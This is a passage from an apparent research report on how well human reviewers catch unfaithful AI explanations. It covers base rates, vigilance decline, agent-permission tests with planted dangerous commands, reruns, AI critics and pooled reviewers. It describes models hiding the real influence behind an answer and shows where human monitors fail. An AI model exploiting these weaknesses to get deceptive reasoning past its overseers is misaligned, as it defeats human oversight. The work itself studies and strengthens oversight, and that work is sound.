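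Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards strictness when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. This feedback lets people see how rare targets are, while people without it may wonder after a long run of "no" answers whether they are missing something. But in visual searches, removing feedback has usually weakened the shift without reversing it. The reversal appears more often when people sort items into categories with unclear boundaries.

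The effect of prevalence may also depend on experience. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, and novices when fractures were rare. Prevalence didn't change either group's sensitivity.

The line between faithful and unfaithful explanations is blurry and reviewers rarely learn the truth, so they would plausibly flag more readily as unfaithful explanations became rarer. But the feedback they do get may push them the other way. If someone investigates every flag but not the explanations that pass, then at a base rate of 5%, A will learn that 285 of 315 flags were wrong and hear nothing about the 20 misses, which would probably make A flag less readily. None of these experiments tested such one-sided feedback, although Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too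 ready to report cancer.

### Applying laboratory results to rare errors

Experiments on AI errors usually make the errors far more common than they would be in ordinary use. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed ratings that an AI system had given to videos of teaching. They rejected 44% of 312 ratings with planted errors and 10% of 960 correct ones, for a *d*′ of about 1.1. About a quarter of the ratings were wrong, so 59% of the experts' rejections were right.

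The next table shows how often flags would be right at three base rates if reviewers kept the hit and false-alarm rates from *EduPanel* and three experiments described earlier. Each experiment measured the detection of wrong answers or planted errors, not unfaithful explanations.

| Experiment | Target | 50% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces | wrong answers | 65% | 9% | 2% |
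| *EduPanel* | planted rating errors | 81% | 19% | 4% |
| Lim and colleagues, plain traces | planted reasoning errors | 93% | 40% | 11% |
| Park and colleagues, usual verdicts | planted contradictions | 93% | 42% | 12% |

If 5% of explanations were unfaithful, even people who were good at finding planted errors would be wrong about most of the explanations they flagged. Reviewers would do worse with the ability that Levy and colleagues measured when they asked people which steps in a trace mattered. If an unbiased reviewer with that ability (*d*′ = 0.15) flagged an explanation, the probability that it was unfaithful would rise only from 5% to 5.6%.

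Reviewers' error rates would probably be different outside the laboratory. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled sets of items in which 10% to 90% were targets. They missed a larger share of the targets as targets became rarer, and in one study they missed more than half when only 10% of items were targets. Combining several people's judgements reduced most kinds of error but not these misses, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most people make.

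Sensitivity is the safest result to generalize from the laboratory, because it changed little in the visual searches. But laboratory participants encounter an error every minute or two, which gives them a reason to keep reading closely. Reviewers who go for days without finding one may start to skim, which would lower their sensitivity below what the experiment suggested.

Whether the criterion becomes stricter or looser affects the number of misses a good deal, but it affects the reliability of a flag much less. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful, and A becomes stricter by as much as the radiologists did. A would then catch about four of them and raise about 165 false alarms. If A became looser by the same amount, as might happen without feedback, A would catch seven or eight and raise about 460 false alarms. About 2.5% of A's flags would be right in the first case and about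 1.6% in the second.

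## How detection changes over long periods of review

Someone who reviews explanations for hours may catch fewer unfaithful ones at the end than at the start. Psychologists call this decline during continuous monitoring the *vigilance decrement*. Research on it began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943.

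In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

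### Three explanations for the decline

Observers may detect fewer targets over time because they become less able to tell targets from other items, because they want more evidence before reporting one, or because their attention lapses and they don't judge some items at all. If a reviewer's hit rate falls from 60% to 48% during a session, each of these causes, acting alone, would produce a different false-alarm rate.

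| What changed | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of session) | 60% | 30% |
| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 48% | 41% |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 48% | 20% |
| A passes one explanation in five without reading it | 48% | 24% |

In vigilance experiments, false alarms usually fall along with hits as the session goes on. This suggests that people start to require more evidence before reporting a signal, that their attention lapses more often, or both. The two explanations predict such similar results that it would take many judgements to tell them apart.

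The criterion may become stricter because people start out expecting too many targets. In support of this, Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe an analysis of 30 studies in which observers at first reported more targets than there were, then reported fewer until their total roughly matched the true number. This would be the prevalence effect developing within a single session.

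The best-known evidence for a loss of sensitivity comes from Raja Parasuraman's 1979 experiments. In one, people listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 per minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could judge from each sound alone. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity (*d*′) fell only when people had to rely on memory at the faster rate.

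In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. The average effect was 0.71, measured relative to the unexplained variation in scores rather than in units of *d*′. One of the largest average effects, 0.91, came from seven conditions in which items were presented slowly and observers did not have to remember a standard. Parasuraman's account predicts no loss in those conditions.

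### When a stricter criterion looks like lower sensitivity

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity are artefacts. If observers already raise almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can lower their hit rate but can barely lower their false-alarm rate. The calculated *d*′ then falls even if their sensitivity hasn't changed.

Suppose a very good reviewer has a true *d*′ of 4 throughout a session and judges 100 unfaithful and 100 faithful explanations in each half. The reviewer's criterion rises from 1.0 in the first half to 1.5 in the second, so the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%. The experimenter will probably see no false alarms in either half and, using the usual correction, enter 0.5 false alarms for each.

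| | Hits | False alarms | True *d*′ | Measured *d*′ | True *c* | Measured *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 84 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second half | 69 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The reviewer seems to have lost half a unit of sensitivity, and the change in criterion looks half as large as it was.

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group's stream included occasional lures, the names of animals without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every response, but when they compared only targets with lures, which people did confuse, sensitivity held steady and the criterion shifted. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) reproduced their results with 130 people in a laboratory, using corrected measures.

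Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that Thomson and colleagues had misinterpreted earlier research. Klein and Feltmate agree that false-alarm rates near zero can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, as can lapses, but they think it goes too far to reject every loss of sensitivity for these reasons. Near-zero false-alarm rates would be less of a problem in most of the explanation studies described earlier, where people often raised false alarms on a quarter or more of the sound items.

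A better way to separate the three explanations is to vary how obvious the targets are. Plotting the share of "yes" responses against signal strength gives an S-shaped *psychometric curve*. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because an observer who isn't paying attention misses even obvious targets. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared such curves from the first and last parts of a visual task and found all three changes among 99 participants.

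Later analyses found less evidence for a loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* applied the method to data from 553 people on a different task and attributed the decline mainly to the criterion and lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* used a fast, noisy display designed to bring out a loss of sensitivity. Its 356 participants adopted a stricter criterion and lapsed more often, but the data provided decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. Shifts in the criterion and lapses are well supported, while a loss of sensitivity probably depends on the task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that researchers still disagree about the underlying cause.

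### How reading explanations differs from watching a clock

Detection falls faster when items arrive quickly or at irregular intervals, when observers must hold a standard in memory, and when targets are faint or brief. Detection is also lower when targets are rare.

People reading explanations avoid some of these conditions because they can usually set their own pace and the text stays in front of them. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study of reasoning traces took 52 seconds per question, while even Parasuraman's slow condition presented a sound every four seconds. But unfaithful explanations may be rare, and their signs are often faint. A reviewer who tries to recall how the system explained a similar case also relies on memory, like the people listening for a louder tone.

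It isn't clear whether varied and demanding material keeps detection from declining over time. The National Academies describe experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources in which detection hardly declined over several hours, although observers missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, watching three displays instead of one made the decline start almost immediately.

Tasks with numbers or words are closer to reading explanations than tasks with lights and tones, but their results are inconsistent. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed 180 people sets of four three-digit numbers, at 1.5 seconds per set, and asked them to report sets that seemed to come from a distribution with a higher average. Over 12 minutes, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but people also got better at estimating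 the averages, and the hit rate changed by only about one percentage point. In another study they cite, people compared pairs of digits, and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. Targets made up 20% of the items in the first study and at most 2% in the second, which may partly explain the difference.

### Long sessions in radiology and airport security

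Reading mammograms is more like reviewing explanations, because trained people examine complex material at their own pace and rarely find a target. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The table compares the start of a session with the 200th case since a break of at least 20 minutes.

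| | Start | 200th case |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Average time per case | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

The share of cancers detected didn't fall significantly, and false alarms became rarer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute this to the experts applying a stricter criterion while their sensitivity stayed the same. They suggest that the experts could become stricter without missing many more cancers because they were recalling many women with only minimal signs of cancer. Pairs of experts who read the same cases in opposite orders showed the same pattern, so easier cases coming later didn't cause it.

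The data are still consistent with a modest decline in detection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that each five additional cases multiplied the odds of detection by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to odds about 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher. In a Norwegian study that they describe, detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases.

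In airport security, the pace of work seems to affect detection more than the length of the session. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 baggage screeners worked for up to an hour instead of the 20 minutes that European rules allow. The screening system inserted images of fake threats to measure their hit rate, which held steady at low and average workloads but fell over time when the workload was high. Most sessions were well short of an hour and the average was 35 minutes, so the study provides less evidence about the second half hour. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier airport study in which screeners who had to judge more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of the fake threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

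### Approving what AI agents do

The closest evidence involving AI comes from people who supervise *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Once per session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

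This is a steep decline, but the testers were judging commands rather than explanations, and its cause is uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the testers, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from a stricter criterion and how much from lapses. If only the criterion changed, it rose by about 0.7, whereas lapses alone would mean that testers late in a session overlooked about 70% of the commands they would have blocked earlier.

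Interviews suggest that people stop reading for several reasons. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study attributes this to habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, not necessarily to growing trust. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people often chose to check less when little was at stake, but some noticed only later that they had stopped checking. Neither study measured detection, and complacency about a reliable system could produce the same behaviour even in a short session.

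No study appears to have measured how well people detect unfaithful explanations as a session goes on, so any estimate is an extrapolation. The next table applies the changes observed in mammography and in Anthropic's test to reviewer A. The fall in the recall rate for mammograms corresponds to a criterion shift of about 0.17.

| Assumed change by late in the session | A's hits | A's false alarms |
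|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% |
| Criterion shift as in mammography | 53% | 24% |
| Criterion shift that would explain Anthropic's test | 33% | 11% |
| Lapses that would explain Anthropic's test | 18% | 9% |

Someone whose only job is reviewing explanations is probably more like the mammogram readers. A programmer who glances at an agent's stated reasons while trying to finish something else is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, and could miss most of what they would have caught at the start.

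### Breaks, rotation and shorter sessions

Mackworth recommended limiting watches to 30 minutes. In his experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling observers how well they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

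Breaks have improved detection less in more realistic tasks. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners spent an hour on simulated baggage checks, either without a break or with ten minutes off after every 20 minutes. Performance didn't fall in either group, though the screeners who took breaks felt less distress.

After a break, the expert mammogram readers were again more willing to recall women, and longer breaks had a stronger effect. Because the extra recalls were mostly false alarms, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose the length of their own sessions. The same shift might be more useful for reviewers who miss many unfaithful explanations. If a break reversed the shift in the table, which is the size of the one in mammography, A would catch seven more of every 100 unfaithful explanations and wrongly flag six more of every 100 faithful ones.

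The case for shorter sessions is strongest when reviewers can't control the pace. At the busy airport checkpoint, stopping after 20 minutes instead of 30 would have avoided a drop of five percentage points in the hit rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes dividing long or high-stakes oversight into shifts and rotating people between tasks, including between work with and without AI. It doesn't measure how these changes affect detection.

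When two people review every item, they could also work in opposite orders, so that they don't reach the same items when both are tired. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* described a planned trial of this idea for pairs of mammogram readers, who normally read each batch in the same order. In the completed trial, which included more than a million women, reversing the order for one reader had no effect in short sessions.

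## Methods that help reviewers detect unfaithful explanations

Breaks and shorter sessions can at best keep reviewers as good as they were at the start. To do better, reviewers usually need evidence that a single explanation doesn't contain, such as a second explanation, a test result, or a fault that an AI assistant has found. Such evidence can raise sensitivity (*d*′). Two-sided arguments and instructions to distrust the system seem mainly to move the threshold, if they have any effect. Adebayo and colleagues' warning about shortcuts led people to reject a defective model with only one of three kinds of explanation.

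### Comparing explanations side by side

When reviewers see one faithful and one unfaithful explanation and have to pick the unfaithful one, they don't need to decide how suspicious an explanation must seem before they flag it. They choose whichever seems more suspicious, so a general reluctance to flag doesn't affect the result.

In theory they also become more accurate. On the usual assumptions, the suspicion that an explanation arouses has a standard deviation of 1, and unfaithful explanations arouse *d*′ more of it on average. The difference in suspicion between the two explanations then has a mean of *d*′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent quantities add. The reviewer is right whenever that difference is positive:

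*P*(correct) = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

If half the explanations are unfaithful, an unbiased reviewer who judges them one at a time is right with probability Φ(*d*′ / 2). That reviewer would need *d*′ to be √2 times as large to be as accurate as when judging pairs. Switching to pairs would raise reviewer A's accuracy from 65% to 71%. With the *d*′ of 0.15 from Levy and colleagues' test, it would raise accuracy only from 53% to 54%.

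The gain can be larger if both explanations answer the same question. A difficult subject or a stilted style may make both look odd, and comparing them cancels out that shared oddness. If the levels of suspicion about the two explanations have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference falls from √2 to 1, and A would be right 78% of the time.

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. Participants first rated each response separately, from 1 to 5, and then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness. For some responses, the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation of its reasons.

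The separate trust ratings did not differ significantly between types of response, and most people agreed that they trusted the assistant whatever it had written. When people ranked the responses, they placed false explanations below ordinary ones (*p* < 0.0000001), but they still trusted a false explanation more than a response in which the assistant only claimed to have thought carefully.

A factor of √2 is too small to account for this, because a difference as clear as the one in the rankings would still have been significant after division by √2. The rating scale probably hid some of the difference, since most answers were near 4 and people could give every response the same score. They had also read all the responses by the time they ranked them.

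The participants judged how trustworthy the explanations were and did not flag explanations as unfaithful. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, so people may have trusted the false ones less because they made less sense. The study is better evidence that comparing explanations helps people notice differences than that people can recognize unfaithfulness.

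Comparing explanations in pairs also has limits in actual oversight. If 5% of explanations are unfaithful, about 90% of random pairs contain no unfaithful explanation, and a reviewer who has to pick one will raise a false alarm on each of those pairs. Two explanations of the same answer may also omit the same hint. And if unfaithful explanations look better than faithful ones, as they did to the law students who disliked a model's true rules, comparison makes reviewers less accurate. A reviewer with a *d*′ of −0.78 would be right 35% of the time with single explanations and 29% of the time with pairs.

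### Changing the input

Reviewers who can run the system again can test an explanation directly. In the walking puzzle, the user guessed an answer, and the model then answered "no", explaining that the walker now faced a different way. A reviewer who suspects that the guess decided the answer would make different predictions from one who accepts the explanation.

| Change to the prompt | If the stated reason decided the answer | If the user's guess decided it |
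|---|---|---|
| Delete the guess | still no | changes to yes |
| Reverse the guess | still no | changes to yes |
| Delete the walker's final turn | changes to yes | still no |

Turpin and colleagues ran the first of these tests, and the answer without the guess was yes. The last test checks only the reason that the explanation gives, so the reviewer doesn't have to suspect the guess. The same approach works on the triangle with a correct hint of 30 cm. A reviewer could change the legs to 9 cm and 12 cm and leave the hint unchanged. A model that works out the perimeter will answer 36 cm, while one that copies the hint will answer 30 cm.

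Models don't always repeat their answers, so a single rerun can mislead. Suppose that when the guess is removed, the model still answers "no" in 20% of runs if the guess decided its original answer, and in 90% if it didn't. A reviewer who reruns the puzzle once and flags any change has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, for a *d*′ of 2.1. If the reviewer reruns it five times and flags the explanation when "no" comes up at most twice, the rates are 94% and 0.9%, for a *d*′ of 4.0, well above the result for any reading task with natural text.

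Those figures apply only if the reviewer knows what to delete. With 20 possible influences and five reruns for each, the reviewer needs 100 runs, and the chance that at least one harmless deletion looks important is 16%. With one rerun for each, that chance rises to 88%.

An AI system can do much of this work. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour in other models and try 5 to 15 changes to the prompt for each case. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function that picks a random number, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars.

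The researchers also asked whether another AI model could predict the effect of such changes without running them. Three tools that read the target model's internal activations did not improve the predictions over reading the transcript alone. Some automated detectors do use internal computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents one, but scores it against labels that experts had made by reading.

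Some tests have no clear result. A change to the prompt may alter several things at once, and Karvonen and colleagues mention outputs that shift for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna. Deleting a hint also changes nothing if the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Reviewers can't delete influences that aren't in the prompt, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that someone is testing it.

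### Predicting answers to related questions

A reviewer can use the explanation to predict the model's answer to a related question and then ask the model that question, instead of looking for a hidden influence. Researchers use the term *counterfactual simulatability* for how well an explanation supports such predictions.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said it was not. The explanation itself contained no factual error.

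Online workers who had passed a qualifying test used a model's explanations to predict its answers to other yes-or-no questions, leaving out any that the explanation didn't settle. Their predictions matched the model's answers 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. How plausible people found an explanation barely correlated with whether it led to correct predictions (about 0.02). A reviewer who flagged the least plausible explanations would therefore have caught few of the misleading ones.

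Chen and colleagues also made models argue for the answer they had rejected. Predictions based on these forced explanations were right only 38% of the time, compared with 83% for normal ones. A reviewer who asked one follow-up question and flagged the explanation if the prediction failed would catch 62% of forced explanations and wrongly flag 17% of normal ones, for a *d*′ of 1.3. Using the majority result of three follow-ups would raise *d*′ to about 1.9 if their results were independent, which they probably aren't. Forced explanations are also easy to detect because they defended wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly.

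Later work suggests that people gain more confidence than accuracy from reading explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 15 of the 700 predictions in each phase and could easily be due to chance. Some people switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

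These people had to predict without seeing the result. A reviewer who also asks the follow-up question learns whether the prediction was right, and this extra step makes the method a test.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, though they tested AI models as predictors, not people. The predictors tried to predict the answers of 18 models, with and without the models' explanations, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors, but in 5 to 15% of cases, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women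 were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

The overall gain is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes achieved 88 to 95% of the original explanations' benefit, although the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer. The remaining 5 to 12% is some evidence that models use information about themselves when explaining their answers.

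Prediction tests can also miss omissions. Chen and colleagues generated their follow-up questions from the explanation, so the questions varied what the explanation mentioned. If a hint decided the answer but the explanation left it out, the follow-up questions might not involve the hint. The tests can also raise false alarms. For example, a model's explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks could be faithful even if the model then denies that pigs can, because it might wrongly believe that pigs are not omnivores.

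Explanations of longer outputs are even harder to test. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that someone who reads "the summary should include the key event" can predict which event a summary will mention, but not its wording. A reviewer would again have to set a threshold for how closely a prediction must match the actual summary.

### Critiques written by AI

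AI systems can also read explanations and point out possible faults. OpenAI trained models to do this for computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that these critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they were better than the critic alone at telling real bugs from imaginary ones.

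Other reports of success leave out false alarms. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. That increase doesn't by itself show a gain in sensitivity. Reviewer A also catches 50% more than reviewer B (60% against 40%), but has the same *d*′ and twice as many false alarms.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people who critiqued an AI's answers to Chinese exam questions in mathematics were right 53.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for the AI's own answers. People who judged critiques of such answers were right 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the AI's own critiques. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 128, so the first gap may amount to only nine answers, which could easily be due to chance.

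Whether help improves reviewers' accuracy seems to depend on whether it includes a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority judgment was right 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5% and people's was 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

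Showing people the search results and quotations that the AI checker found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, which implies about 85% on the difficult sentences. This evidence helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Also showing the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

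The same pattern appears in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). On 122 questions where a model had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers helped them considerably when the model was right but barely when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller subtasks themselves without seeing the model's answers.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. The model, GPT-4, answered 75% of the difficult questions correctly. Reading its arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate when it was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. This could happen if the arguments simply made participants more willing to reject the model's answers, right or wrong. If three-quarters of the answers are right, a gain of nine percentage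 points on wrong answers and a loss of three on right ones leave total accuracy unchanged. In a second experiment, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

These studies measured the detection of bugs, flaws and false statements, not unfaithful explanations. Critics may be less useful for unfaithful explanations, because many of these are faulty only in what they omit. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that none of them caught were all omissions. Experts in *EduPanel* had a similar but milder difficulty with an AI's ratings of teaching, catching 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives.

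Pooling critics increases false objections, an effect Litvak did not measure. If each of five critics wrongly objects to 10% of sound explanations, and their errors are independent, at least one will object to 41% of sound explanations. A critic that can rerun the model avoids some of these false objections, because it can test whether an explanation omitted an influence before reporting the omission to a person.

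### AI reviewers and accounts of checking

Some organisations let an AI model make the decision as well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five AI reviewers on 19 restaurant recommendations. A user wanted, for example, a French restaurant in Nashville that was cheap and had good food and service. An assistant recommended a restaurant that met either every requirement or all but one. The reviewer also saw customer reviews. If the restaurant failed a requirement, one of these reviews showed it.

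The researchers varied what the assistant claimed to have done. It gave no account of its work, a short summary, a detailed account of each requirement, or a detailed account with an added claim that it had rechecked the requirement that a wrong recommendation failed. The table combines results from all five models. When the reviewer rejected a recommendation, it counted as a hit if the recommendation was wrong and a false alarm if it was right.

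| Account of checking | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have rechecked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Across the experiment's 4,551 judgements, reviewers named the requirement that the restaurant had failed in 98% of the hits, so they weren't catching errors by rejecting everything. But longer accounts made them reject sound recommendations more often. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next was the most affected, with false alarms rising from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Claude models from Anthropic rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

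Chen and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in the criterion, and their figures are consistent with this. If *d*′ had stayed at 2.42 while false alarms rose to 60%, the models would have been expected to miss about one of the 285 wrong recommendations that came with a detailed account, but they actually missed none. With so few misses, the small rise in *d*′ is weak evidence that they discriminated better.

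In other work, plausible explanations made AI judges readier to accept. The results may differ because these reviewers were told to check claims against the evidence, and each extra claim gave them more to check. In about 60% of their wrong rejections, they cited difficulty telling which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen3-Next's false alarms from 96% to 65% with the longest account. Hit rates stayed at 95% or higher for every model in every condition, so the labels improved sensitivity. Longer accounts still raised false alarms in the three more suspicious models.

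The reviewers still used the evidence in front of them when an unfaithful explanation falsely claimed that a requirement had been rechecked. This result is useful for oversight in which the evidence is complete, but it doesn't extend to unfaithful explanations that hide the only sign of trouble. If a concealed error looks exactly like sound work, a reviewer will reject both equally often. Qwen3-Next might then catch 96% of concealed errors but also reject 96% of sound work, for a *d*′ of zero. Its stated confidence would not reveal the problem, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

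### Practice on known cases

An organisation could show reviewers what they miss by mixing explanations it knows are unfaithful into the ones they review, much as airports insert images of fake threats into baggage scans. The airport studies described earlier did not compare screeners with and without these images, so they don't show whether the practice improves detection or how it affects false alarms. No study appears to have tested it on reviewers of explanations.

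Planted hints are a practical source of test cases. The organisation can select unfaithful explanations as Young did and, for contrast, use cases where the hint agreed with the answer the model gives without it. The explanations in those contrast cases are less certain to be faithful, because they may be unfaithful about something else.

With 100 hidden test cases, an organisation could estimate A's hit rate to within about five percentage points (one standard error). If unfaithful explanations are rare, it could estimate the false-alarm rate from the share of explanations A flags in ordinary work. When 5% of those explanations are unfaithful, A flags 31.5% of them all, close to the true false-alarm rate of 30%.

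Test cases might also change reviewers' behavior. They make unfaithful explanations more common, which should make reviewers more willing to flag explanations, and they correct the one-sided feedback that reviewers get if someone investigates only the explanations they flag. If 10 of 1,000 ordinary explanations were unfaithful, and the test cases reversed a shift in A's criterion as large as the radiologists', A would catch about two more of the 10 and raise about 130 more false alarms.

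Reviewers' sensitivity could improve only if explanations contain signs of unfaithfulness that reviewers can learn. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned such signs from labelled explanations, and test cases with feedback would give human reviewers similar examples. But reviewers who practise on planted hints may learn to recognise little else, so the test cases would need to include other kinds of unfaithfulness.

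The organisation should also record what reviewers do after noticing a problem. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings in those cases, barely more than the 17% they revised when the AI was right.

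## What the detection rates imply for oversight based on explanations

An organisation can ask several people to read the same explanation, or have one person read many explanations from the same system until a pattern appears. Either approach can compensate for weak individual judgement, but only to the extent that the errors in those judgements have different causes.

### Several reviewers for one explanation

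Suppose three people with reviewer A's rates (60% hits and 30% false alarms) read the same explanation without conferring. If their errors are independent, all three miss an unfaithful explanation with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, and all three pass a faithful one with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. The group's hit and false alarm rates depend on how many flags the organisation requires before it acts.

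| Rule | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Any of three flags | 94% | 66% | 1.12 | −0.96 |
| At least two of three flag | 65% | 22% | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| All three flag | 22% | 3% | 1.14 | 1.36 |

Every rule for combining three reviewers' votes raises sensitivity by about the same amount. The rules differ mainly in the criterion they set, meaning how readily the group flags an explanation. Acting on any single flag catches 94% of unfaithful explanations largely because the group flags so many explanations. Voting also loses information about how suspicious each reviewer was. If the reviewers gave ratings and the organisation averaged them, *d*′ would rise by a factor of √3, to 1.35.

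These gains shrink when reviewers find the same explanations suspicious. If the suspicion levels of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ among explanations of the same kind, the average of *n* ratings has a sensitivity of

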